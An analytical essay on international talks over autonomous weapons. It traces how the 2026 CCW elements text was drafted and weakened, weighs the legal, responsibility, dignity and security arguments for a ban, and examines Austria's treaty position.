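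The drafts include **limits on targets, duration and area**, but as the ICRC pointed out, no version sets a maximum number of square kilometres or hours. China still found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. The United Arab Emirates supported all the limits on the understanding that they would vary with the operation.

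The December draft also called for restricting autonomous weapons to military objects, but that restriction was gone by July. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would have excluded civilian vehicles that an army is using temporarily. The ICRC limit is one of the few proposals that would have given engineers and commanders a rule they could check before launch.

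**The number of engagements** was in the July draft but not in the suggestions debated on 1 September. The chair's supporters regarded it as covered by "scale of operation". Norway, Nigeria, Egypt, Portugal, Ireland and the ICRC wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway argued that a weapon which must obtain a new authorisation after a set number of strikes stays closer to its commander's intentions. A cap does little to prevent a first mistaken strike, but it can limit how many times the weapon repeats the mistake before a person reviews the strikes. The chair said the revised draft followed the group's 2023 report, which refers to types of target, duration and scope.

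Under the December draft, a system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This was the measure that dealt most directly with software that learns. It would have stopped a munition sent to attack radars from adding the trucks beside them to its targets on its own.

The later wording allowed a change if a human authorised it. Belgium was concerned that this human might be an employee of the manufacturer, so it wanted to specify someone operating the system. Israel would have forbidden only changes that violate the laws of war, because a lawful update might take place within limits set beforehand. The United States objected on practical and legal grounds. The measure was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye stated for the record that it did not rule out autonomous functions within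 mission parameters that a human had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the adopted report, so the measure seems to have been dropped in the final hours.

**Deactivation** could take two forms in the December draft, joined by "and/or". Either people could switch the weapon off in a timely manner, or it had a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A timer that destroys a munition after ten hours would meet the second option, but it would not protect a bus that enters the search area in the second hour. The United States objected to "timely" because the laws of war set no abstract time limits. It borrowed from the Convention's protocol on mines to propose deactivation, where feasible, once a weapon no longer serves its military purpose. It also proposed a separate measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement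 where feasible, to address the worry that hours might pass between a human decision and its effects. This measure would do more to protect the bus than a timer, but an army could avoid it by buying munitions that make intervention infeasible.

Delegates also disagreed about whether states must apply the measures. Israel asked for "can include, where appropriate", and Australia could not accept measures that applied in all circumstances. Egypt, Belgium and the ICRC wanted them to be mandatory. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence for describing them as neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped the negotiators, but it leaves unclear whether commanders must apply the measures. The United States considered three measures always necessary: a chain of command, an assessment of effects and steps to limit civilian harm. In its view, feasibility affects how thoroughly an army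 carries these out, and whether it takes the others at all.

The ICRC replied that the measures set no thresholds and reflect existing military practice, so requiring all of them would put little burden on careful armies. This argument is persuasive for limits on area and time, which every competent user sets anyway, but less so for deactivation after launch, which may be impossible for a small munition under heavy jamming.

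### What went in the last week

The group officially adopted the text on 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The table combines this account with those of the chair and France.

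| What went | What earlier drafts had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transfer | States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | The chair deleted paragraph 34 of the July draft on 3 September |
| Design and development | States had to take the prohibitions and measures into account from the design stage | The adopted text no longer refers to either |
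| Ethical considerations | Commanders were to give them "due regard" | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required all four | The chair's summary speaks instead of use and effects that people can understand |
| Changes of mission by the machine | A human had to carry out or authorise any major change | Present on the afternoon of 4 September, absent after adoption |
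| Review of modified weapons | A new legal check after changes to targeting functions or expected effects | States could not agree on when and how to require it |
| Details of testing | Testing in realistic and varied conditions | France listed the technical details as missing |

According to the chair, the paragraph on manufacture was deleted because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might make existing duties look optional. Austria and Brazil both regretted the deletion, though Brazil expected future work to resolve the issue.

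The removal of the predictability and reliability requirements probably matters more to human control. The ICRC had called them essential to making human control meaningful. A commander can't limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour varies unpredictably, whatever the chain of command. The shorter text also gives testers no definite predictability requirement to measure against. Defenders of the text could reply that it still implies one, because people can only anticipate the effects of a fairly predictable weapon, but a manufacturer who wants to sell an opaque system will find that implication easy to dispute.

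Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version covers only the laws of war, whereas the drafts referred to international law more broadly. The chair's summary uses a slightly broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United States had proposed on 1 September. Norway understood that phrase to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in wartime, and Australia understood it to include the law on state responsibility. The narrowing may therefore be smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests, but the phrase still would not cover police and border forces using such weapons outside an armed conflict.

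Neither France nor Human Rights Watch lists the chain of command, the limits on effects or deactivation among the losses. Switzerland warned on 1 September that the practical measures were already much reduced, but it accepted the 3 September draft as a minimum.

### Whether the text sets a new legal standard

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that the text's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war. It said they do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that provisions with the word "must" reflect existing duties and bind each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that its consent did not make these provisions customary law. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards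 a binding instrument.

Israel and Australia had likewise told the group that human control is a means of obeying the law and not a separate duty. The ICRC agrees that it had asked for no new rule on this point, but it holds that the existing rules already oblige people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, so a state that cannot do so is breaking the law today. Israel holds that the law prescribes an outcome and leaves states free to decide how to reach it. Both sides could therefore accept the phrase "no new standard" while disagreeing about what the existing standard requires. A week later, Russia accepted human control as an important element but left its specific forms and methods to each state.

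Belgium and Ireland had wanted the paragraphs to do more than restate the law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria pointed out at a 2025 session that the treaty on cluster munitions, among other agreements, had added to the laws of war, and that making such additions is part of a state's job. But the expert group worked by consensus on a text whose legal nature was undecided, so any state content with the existing law could refuse an addition.

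### What the text prohibits

The December draft had three prohibitions on use. The first covered autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or for any other reason cannot be used lawfully. The second covered any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The third covered attacks on civilians and civilian objects with autonomous weapons. The July draft had the same prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33, and the chair and France both describe prohibitions as part of the adopted text.

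All of these repeat duties that states already have. Unlike the protocol on blinding lasers, the text does not ban any category of weapon that would otherwise be lawful, and it does not ban targeting people with autonomous weapons. Because the paragraph on manufacture was deleted, the text also has no provision against building or selling a weapon that a state could never lawfully use, although parties to Additional Protocol I must still conduct their own weapons reviews.

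Under the adopted text, lack of human control is not in itself a ground for prohibition. It was one in the November 2024 draft, but by December 2025 human control had moved out of the prohibitions and was instead described as "needed" for compliance with the law. It has the same role in the adopted text.

The prohibition on uncontrollable effects restores part of what was lost. If nobody can anticipate or limit what a weapon will do, nobody controls it in the ICRC's sense, and its use is forbidden. The munition searching 400 square kilometres for radars would probably be unlawful over farmland where engineers had parked similar radars next to villages. It could be lawful over an uninhabited desert, even if nobody watched it for ten hours, because its commander could predict fairly accurately what it might hit.

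The ICRC wants additional rules because, in its view, existing law allows results like the one in the desert. Many campaigners would still object to a future weapon so reliable that its user could foresee its effects in a city as well as in a desert. The adopted wording would give them little support, because each improvement in the weapon makes its effects easier to anticipate, which weakens the case for prohibition.

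## Arguments for and against banning weapons without human control

A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are foreseeable needs arguments that still hold when the weapons work well. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) distinguishes objections to what machines can do, objections to what people should let them do, and worries about peace between states. The four arguments below, about law, responsibility, dignity and security, combine these concerns to different degrees, and they do not all support the same ban.

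### The legal argument

The ICRC and the philosopher Peter Asaro both argue from the laws of war to human control. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The laws of war require a judgement about whether each particular attack is lawful.
2. Only people can make that judgement.
3. People cannot make it about an attack they do not control.
4. So people must control each attack, and states should ban weapons that prevent this.

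The ICRC gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can obey the law only through human decisions. The second is that the judgements are hard to reduce to formulas. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the other side loses that protection during the theft, even though both thefts would look the same on camera.

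Asaro (2012) makes a similar point in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, using the ICRC's guidance on when civilians take a direct part in fighting. Under that guidance, a civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Applying this test requires understanding tactics, causes and intentions. Asaro contrasts it with the rules of chess, which a computer can follow without interpreting them.

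The claim that only people can make legal judgements about attacks could mean that software isn't good enough at them, or that the law makes people answerable for them however good the software is. The first reading is a poor basis for a permanent treaty, because software improves. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives, and software has advanced a great deal since then. The second reading doesn't depend on the state of technology, but it restricts machines less. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, as long as a person judges whether they do so well enough for the attack to be lawful. A commander who relies on a well-tested sensor to recognise tanks may still be making the required judgement.

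Critics of the third premise reply that commanders can judge an attack in advance. The ICRC accepts this only under tight limits on targets, area and time, and adds that instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves. Commanders can judge in advance that a warship will still be a military objective hours later, but they cannot do the same for a soldier, who may fall unconscious at any moment and could then no longer lawfully be attacked.

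The legal argument makes a good case for strict limits on autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for banning all of them. Asaro goes further and calls for an informed human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force". That requirement would prohibit a ship's gun from firing automatically at a piloted aircraft over an empty sea, which the rules on attacks do not seem to forbid.

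### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia have argued that the existing laws of war suffice. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024), a report on a conference in Vienna, counts both among the few states that have opposed binding rules, along with Britain and Israel. Their argument can be put this way: if nobody can use a weapon lawfully, it is already illegal and a ban adds nothing, but if an army can use it lawfully, a ban takes away a legitimate weapon, perhaps one that would have spared civilians. This objection is awkward for anyone who argues for a ban on the ground that existing law already requires human control.

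Supporters of a treaty reply that states disagree about which weapons are already illegal. The ICRC concedes that rigorous weapons reviews should lead to many of the limits it proposes. But a state that regards human control as optional may approve a weapon that another state would reject, and both can claim to be following the law. At the Vienna conference, Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, said that existing law was not an "empty room", but he wanted one new instrument to clarify how the law applies and another to ban weapons that operate outside any human control.

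States have also often made special rules for weapons that the general rules already covered. An early rule about control, from 1907, required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. States restricted landmines in 1980, added requirements such as fencing and monitoring in 1996, and a year later most of them banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

The landmine ban is a direct answer to the second half of the dilemma, because an army could use anti-personnel mines lawfully. In *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the example of mines around a fixed installation, in ground that is marked and fenced to keep civilians out. States gave up such uses in exchange for a clear rule, but they did so after decades of civilian casualties, and there is no comparable record for autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC, however,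 points to bans that came before widespread use, on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995.

The claim that existing law is sufficient is therefore a weak objection to writing down what the law requires. It is a stronger objection to a treaty that would ban lawful uses, because supporters must show what the world would gain by giving up those uses.

### The responsibility argument

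Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft knew they were surrendering, but perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument can be set out in four steps:

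1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. None of them can fairly be held responsible.
4. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, he argues, we treat them like vermin, and their families cannot learn who killed them or why. He then rejects each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what a machine that learns will do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose to bomb those soldiers. The machine cannot suffer, so nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow compares such weapons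 to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed.

Most objections are to the third premise. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can punish commanders who knew or should have known that subordinates would commit crimes and did nothing to stop or punish them. In the 2013 report to the United Nations that helped start the talks, Christof Heyns considered extending the doctrine to machines, but doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to be held liable. The doctrine also fits machines poorly because it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime. It would be simpler to hold commanders responsible for their own decision to launch, as we do when they fire artillery knowing that shells may land off target.

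Sparrow accepts this comparison for the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he likened to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The responsibility gap appears only when a weapon chooses targets based on something like its own beliefs and values. That description hardly fits a munition that matches radar signals against a library, so the argument covers fewer weapons than campaigners tend to assume.

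*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. Victims' families would then have someone to hold to account. But if the machine committed an atrocity that nobody could foresee, imprisoning a general who had accepted liability without being at fault would still look unjust. The promise might be more useful for preventing harm, since few generals would sign it without insisting on tight limits on the machine's use.

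States can also be responsible for what their forces do. Heyns suggested relying more on this, except where armed groups use the weapons. However, compensation paid by a state doesn't deter individuals the way a prison sentence might. He also suggested naming a responsible person before each use, dividing responsibility among several people, and fitting the weapons with recorders and requiring investigators to review the footage after every lethal strike. Such recordings could make a machine's conduct easier to reconstruct than a soldier's.

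It is hard to blame any one person for an accident with a complex weapon, even when people are in charge of it. A Patriot crew approved the launch that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, but software, equipment and training all contributed to the accident, and US Central Command found nobody negligent. Sparrow accepts that war always involves accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he argues that it is unethical to use a weapon whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

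Whether that is typical depends on the weapon and its user. It may be true of an opaque learning system sent out with few limits, but not of a weapon with known behaviour used by an officer who understands it. States can close most of the responsibility gap by requiring such an officer for every use, so the responsibility argument supports a standard of human control better than a ban on autonomy.

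### The dignity argument

Heyns and Asaro object to machines selecting people to kill even if the machines obey the law. Their view can be stated in this form:

1. It is wrong to kill people unless a human being has considered their lives in deciding to kill them.
2. A machine that matches people to a target profile cannot grasp the value of a life.
3. When the machine makes the selection, no human being has considered the people it kills.
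4. So killing people in this way is wrong, even if it is lawful and fewer people die.

Heyns suggested that even if autonomous weapons complied with the law and saved lives on average, it might still be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill. On this view, a person has to make the decision and bear the burden of each death. According to Amanda Sharkey, Heyns later said that the weapons also compromise the dignity of the people on whose behalf an army uses them, who lose the chance to act as moral agents.

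Asaro draws an analogy with the courts, arguing that people on trial have a right to a human judge who can question whether a rule fits their case. An automated judge would violate that right, he argues, however accurate its verdicts were. The analogy is strained, because human attackers don't give enemy soldiers a hearing either.

In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to a later article by Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves (2016) deny that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted ones. They argue that an artillery shell shows its victims no more respect than a robot would. If an army may send soldiers on a mission, and machines would kill fewer civilians, they argue, sending the machines seems consistent with respect. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, Pop questions the notion of dignity itself. If dignity comes from people's capacity to choose for themselves, as Kant held, any force that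 damages this capacity violates dignity.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* answers that respect is something moral agents owe one another, so it matters who makes the decision, and that nobody is claiming death by robot is a worse way to die. This does distinguish autonomous weapons from a shell aimed at a particular trench, because a person chose the trench, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a category and an area, and the sensor picks the individual. Mines work the same way, but they are a poor example for critics of this argument, since most states have banned the anti-personnel kind. Heyns counts the delegation of killing to a device among the reasons for that ban, though the harm to civilians was the main one.

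A night raid on a barracks is a harder case for defenders of the dignity argument. The planners know that soldiers will die in their beds, but they consider the building and its military value, not the people in it. If that is respectful enough, so is sending an autonomous munition against the soldiers in a known trench, since the commander has arguably considered them about as much. The first premise would condemn a great deal of ordinary warfare unless it is read loosely enough to permit some autonomous weapons as well.

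Sparrow has conceded much of this. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the article Jenkins and Purves were replying to, he writes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. In his view, the strongest form of the respect argument works only if we think of the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, what respect requires is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow still thinks this is enough to support a prohibition. States can create a convention that only people may select people to kill, just as they have created conventions about prisoners and the dead, but they would need a further reason to do so.

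Amanda Sharkey also concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity but are not unique in this, and she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. That seems right, because many people share the revulsion behind the dignity argument, but it is hard to explain in terms of dignity why that revulsion should apply only to autonomous weapons.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people does not depend on the dignity argument. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC asked the expert group to add a paragraph forbidding states to develop or use autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would apply whether the triggering resulted from the weapon's design or from how an army used it. It would also cover any other target profile that represents people. States adopted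 the elements text without the proposed paragraph.

The ICRC's wording resembles the definition in the 1997 landmine treaty, and both depend on what sets the weapon off rather than on who dies. A munition that identifies a tank by its shape would remain legal even though it kills the crew. A strict version of the dignity argument would forbid that too, because the crew also die as a result of a machine's classification. The ICRC's rule is easier for an engineer to apply, but it needs a justification separate from the dignity argument.

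One argument for a ban is the risk of illegal killing. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons without human control would not seriously endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. States disagree on how to signal surrender. Belgium, France and others treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury could be denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors.

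The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Human Rights Watch (2025) warns that even the threat of using them could frighten people away from peaceful protests. The elements text covers only armed conflict, but if no state developed the weapons, police forces could not acquire them. Finally, the ICRC is concerned that states or armed groups might modify the weapons to commit worse violations, and that criminals or terrorists might obtain them.

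Opponents of a ban could point to places where civilians are not supposed to be. Heyns's report describes South Korean guard robots, built for the demilitarised zone, which detect people by infrared. People operated the robots, but an automatic mode was available. In a closed zone, the sensor would rarely have to distinguish civilians from soldiers. But North Korean soldiers have crossed that border to defect, and a heat signature does not show a person's intent, so the example supports the ICRC's position. A better objection would be that a future weapon might reliably recognise surrender and injury, though the risks of policing and misuse would remain.

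### The security argument

Asaro and Heyns also fear what autonomous weapons would do to relations between states. The premises are roughly these:

1. Autonomous weapons can act and respond faster than people can follow.
2. Opposing systems could therefore start or widen a fight that no government wants.
3. The weapons spare their users' soldiers and spread easily, so they make force more tempting and put it in more hands.
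4. A ban would reduce these dangers by more than it would cost in lost defence.
5. So states should agree on a ban.

Asaro's analogy for the second premise is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a 1,000-point (9 per cent) fall in the Dow Jones index. An exchange can suspend trading or cancel a mistaken trade, but nobody can undo a missile strike. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly includes failures that cascade at machine speed in its list of military objections.

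Heyns supports the third premise by pointing out that fear of losing soldiers restrains governments from going to war. If machines did the fighting, each war might kill fewer people, but there might be more wars and more deaths overall. Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose argument Amanda Sharkey summarises, raises the graver possibility that swarms of autonomous weapons might be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them, which would reward whoever struck first.

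The fourth premise is the most disputed. At a debate recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a European company that makes military AI, argued that democracies must not lose an AI arms race to authoritarian states. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, the moderator, mentioned the related argument that automated weapons deter attacks and so help keep the peace. Chris Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, asked how anyone would hold countries to account for breaking their promises. Helsing has a commercial interest, but the worry is reasonable, because a ban that only law-abiding states obeyed would weaken the armies most likely to fight within the law.

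Sparrow predicted in 2007 that as soon as one country could field weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a strong incentive to follow, because oversight slows a weapon down. Supporters of a ban can cite this prediction as a reason for states to agree before an arms race begins, while opponents can use it to argue that a state might fare badly if it kept to the agreement and a rival did not.

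Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the ICRC's president, told the Vienna conference that treaties on weapons such as mines have saved lives even though some states never ratified them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, added that a treaty would not stop anyone from developing defences against autonomous weapons. A reciprocal ban may also be possible. Peixi Xu, a professor in Beijing, said at the 2025 debate that China would accept a binding prohibition if the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to a total ban. Xu was not speaking for the government, and the condition would be hard to meet.

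How much a law-abiding state would lose depends largely on how broad the ban is. A ban on all autonomous weapons would leave its ships exposed to missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each defensive shot. If the ban covered only weapons that target people, the state could keep its missile defences, its automatic guns against drones and its radar-hunting munitions. It would be at a disadvantage mainly in fighting infantry.

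But a narrow ban would also do little to prevent accidental escalation, because it would still allow automatic defences, which are the fastest systems. A rule that these defences may hit only the incoming weapon, not its launch site, would address that danger more directly.

A treaty could also only partly limit the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Fewer weapons in state arsenals would mean fewer to steal, sell or capture, but a group that builds its own from a commercial drone and freely available software would be unaffected. The security argument gives states good reasons to limit autonomous weapons together, but its strength depends on how many states join and whether they could check compliance.

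### The case for autonomy

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he hypothesizes that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do. They would only have to be better than people, who sometimes commit war crimes and make careless mistakes.

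Heyns's report sets out the case for autonomous weapons. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and they do not rape. They can also take risks that nobody should ask of a soldier. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to survive, but a robot could move closer and hold its fire until someone shot at it. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would turn the laws of war and an army's own rules into constraints and block any strike that broke them. He argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that if machines came to follow the law better than people, there might even be a moral imperative to use them. Some human rights groups have already argued, similarly, that armies should use precision bombs where they have them.

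Arkin does not want armies to deploy the weapons straight away. In a later article, he favours a moratorium until states agree on definitions and research shows whether the humanitarian benefits are real. He says there that he would not oppose a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian casualties.

The military case against a ban concerns speed and jamming. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, told the 2025 debate that armies need computers to cope with very fast attacks and attacks by many drones at once. Sparrow noted in 2007 that the radio link between a weapon and its overseer is an obvious target for an enemy, and that losing it could disable a whole force of robots. Neither speed nor jamming requires a machine to select people as targets. Missile defences fire at objects, and a drone that loses its link can still steer itself to a vehicle its operator has already chosen.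 Jamming is an argument for letting a machine select new targets only in cases where no operator could have chosen one before the link failed.

Arkin's comparison is also open to question, because autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers who have equally good sensors and software. If an ethical governor works, an army could install it on a weapon that a soldier operates, where it could block the soldier's shots but never choose a target. That would prevent many of the crimes and mistakes that trouble Arkin while keeping a person in control, so the advantage of full autonomy is likely to be much smaller. Asaro likewise wants research money to go towards improving human decisions.

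Machines would also obey criminal orders that some soldiers would refuse. Heyns repeated the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A machine without anger may commit fewer crimes of passion, but it offers no protection against a government that wants a massacre. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and erode moral restraint by making violence routine. Heyns also worried that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it, as soldiers sometimes do when they spare a lawful target out of pity.

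### If machines outperformed soldiers

Suppose realistic trials showed soldiers wrongly killing a civilian in 10 of every 1,000 strikes, and autonomous weapons in only 2. These figures are invented, but real trials could produce a similar result, and a ban should not depend on assuming they never will. If everything else stayed the same, keeping soldiers in charge would mean eight more civilians wrongly killed per 1,000 strikes.

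If software could tell civilians from fighters, one legal objection to these weapons would no longer apply. The objection about proportionality would still hold, because knowing that a man is a fighter does not settle whether killing him justifies the likely harm to the family next door. Somebody would still have to judge that, in advance or at the time, so there would still be a case for limiting the area and duration of a weapon's use.

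Better performance would also weaken the responsibility argument. The more predictable a weapon is, the fairer it is to hold the person who launches it responsible for the results. It would still be somewhat hard to assign responsibility if the weapon made rare mistakes that nobody could explain.

The dignity argument would still stand, since it never depended on how well the weapons perform. Heyns held that no level of technical competence could outweigh it. But its defenders would have to justify the eight deaths. They might reply that we also refuse to torture people even when torture might save lives. That comparison works only if selection by a machine wrongs a person as gravely as torture does, which the example of the barracks makes hard to believe. The eight would also be civilians, while most of the people the ban protected from such selection would be fighters whom the enemy may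 lawfully kill anyway. Dignity alone does not seem strong enough to justify those deaths.

Greater accuracy would weaken the security argument for a ban the least. It would not make the weapons slower or stop them from spreading, and armies and armed groups would want them more. It could also encourage more strikes. If the error rate fell to a fifth, more than five times as many strikes would still produce more errors overall.

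If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than people, the case for a ban based only on their mistakes would therefore fail, but some other arguments for banning weapons that target people would still hold. If such a weapon could recognise surrender, the ICRC's strongest legal reason for a ban would be much weaker. Its concern about misuse might grow, however, because a sensor that can identify fighters by their appearance and behaviour could be reset to identify members of an ethnic group.

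Arkin and the ICRC both want restraint now, but Arkin would wait for research before deciding on a ban, while the ICRC wants a ban before anyone deploys the weapons. Waiting has one clear advantage, since a ban might prevent the research that would show whether the weapons save lives. But Heyns warned in 2013 that once a technology is available, the interests behind it may be too powerful to control. States could ban the weapons now and relax the rule later if the evidence justified it, which would be much easier than taking the weapons away from armies that had come to depend on them.

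## Austria's position and the campaign for a treaty

Austria wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulates the rest. Austrian politicians often shorten this to a call for a ban, which makes the proposal sound broader than it is.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the Convention's parties to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons. Their proposal was for a mandate for talks, so it did not list the weapons a treaty would prohibit. The parties did not take up the proposal.

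In a statement to the expert group the following March, Austria (2019) called human control "by weapons design and by use" a prerequisite for obeying the law. Engineers control a weapon through its design when they fix what it can treat as a target, and commanders control its use when they choose where and when to switch it on. Operators would have to understand the target profiles, and people would have to be able to trace and understand every choice the system made. Austria rejected self-learning systems that change their own target profiles. It also worried that armies collect little reliable data during combat, and that software that learns from combat data may multiply the errors. Austria opposed weapons that target people, saying, "We cannot accept that a system might choose to attack humans."

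### What Austria would ban and what it would regulate

Austria set out its position most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. It also proposed prohibiting those that select and engage people "in a manner that violates" their dignity and worth and offends humanity or public conscience, the two standards named in the Martens clause. States would regulate all other autonomous weapons to ensure meaningful human control over their use.

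Austria already considers weapons with uncontrollable effects illegal, so a ban on them would mainly settle arguments about what the law requires. But the ban could be strict, depending on what "explain" means. Suppose trials show that an image classifier mistakes a lorry for a tank once in every thousand sightings, and nobody can say why it makes any particular mistake. Its behaviour is predictable on average, but its individual decisions can't be explained, which is true of many machine-learning systems. The ban would keep most of these systems out of targeting if an adequate explanation must give a reason for each choice, as Austria suggested in 2019, but it would allow most of them if a well-measured error rate is enough.

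The dignity clause is more ambiguous. It may mean that a machine violates a person's dignity whenever it selects that person as a target, which would make every autonomous weapon aimed at people illegal, as the ICRC wants. Or the words "in a manner that violates" may limit the ban to some of these weapons. Austria's 2019 statement favours the broad reading. But at UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Austria (2025) repeated the clause and also asked for more discussion of the "rules and limits" that anti-personnel systems need, which sounds more like regulation than a ban. The ambiguity may help Austria keep allies who disagree about a complete ban on targeting people. Negotiators would still have to resolve it, because a guard robot that detects intruders by their body heat and fires at them would be illegal on the broad reading but might be legal on the narrow one.

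Austria lists what meaningful human control requires for the weapons that remain legal. The people responsible need a working understanding of the weapon and an adequate assessment of where they will use it. Depending on the weapon and the setting, they may have to limit how long and over what area it operates, how many engagements it carries out and what types of target it attacks. An operator must also be able to assess the foreseeable effects legally and morally.

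The elements text of September 2026 is weaker than this. It does not mention the number of engagements or any moral assessment, and it covers only armed conflict, whereas Austria wants rules that take account of human rights law. Austria also sees no reason to call the weapons "lethal", since the laws of war protect civilians from injury as well as death. Reaching Critical Will reports that Austria and Belgium accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the expert group but would have preferred "meaningful".

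In May 2025, Austria warned that a treaty must not let states escape its rules through "nominal human input", such as an officer who approves every proposal from a machine. It also argued that the effectiveness of a weapons review depends on how specific its rules are. For example, whether an operator can set a munition's maximum search area is a yes-or-no question, which leaves a reviewer far less room for interpretation than whether the munition is "controllable".

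Austrian diplomats and politicians often describe their aims more broadly than Austria's two-part proposal does. Austria said in 2025 that humans must make decisions over life and death and cannot delegate them to machines. Taken literally, that would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a piloted aircraft, which the proposal would not necessarily forbid.

On 30 November 2026, the foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted unanimously for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The headline of the parliamentary press release, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), says that Austria demands a ban on autonomous weapons, but the resolution is narrower. In it, the three governing parties ask the foreign minister to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons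 without human control over their critical functions, particularly target selection and the use of force. They also want a legal framework for all other autonomous weapons and a common position among EU states.

The resolution's proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate "other" ones makes sense only if people can control the critical functions in advance, by limiting what a weapon may select, where, and for how long. Otherwise the ban would cover all autonomous weapons, since they all select and engage targets by themselves, and there would be none left to regulate. If such limits count as control, the resolution fits the 2024 submission fairly well, except that it does not mention dignity or weapons aimed at people.

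The Greens wanted to go further and pass a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and select and attack human targets. Gudrun Kugler of the conservative ÖVP agreed with their main demands but did not want Austria to act alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that Austria needed such a law to be credible abroad, and claimed that the resistance came from a single section of the defence ministry. His criticism has some merit, since Austria could bind its own army without waiting for Russia or the United States. A national law would also have forced Austria to decide what the dignity clause means.

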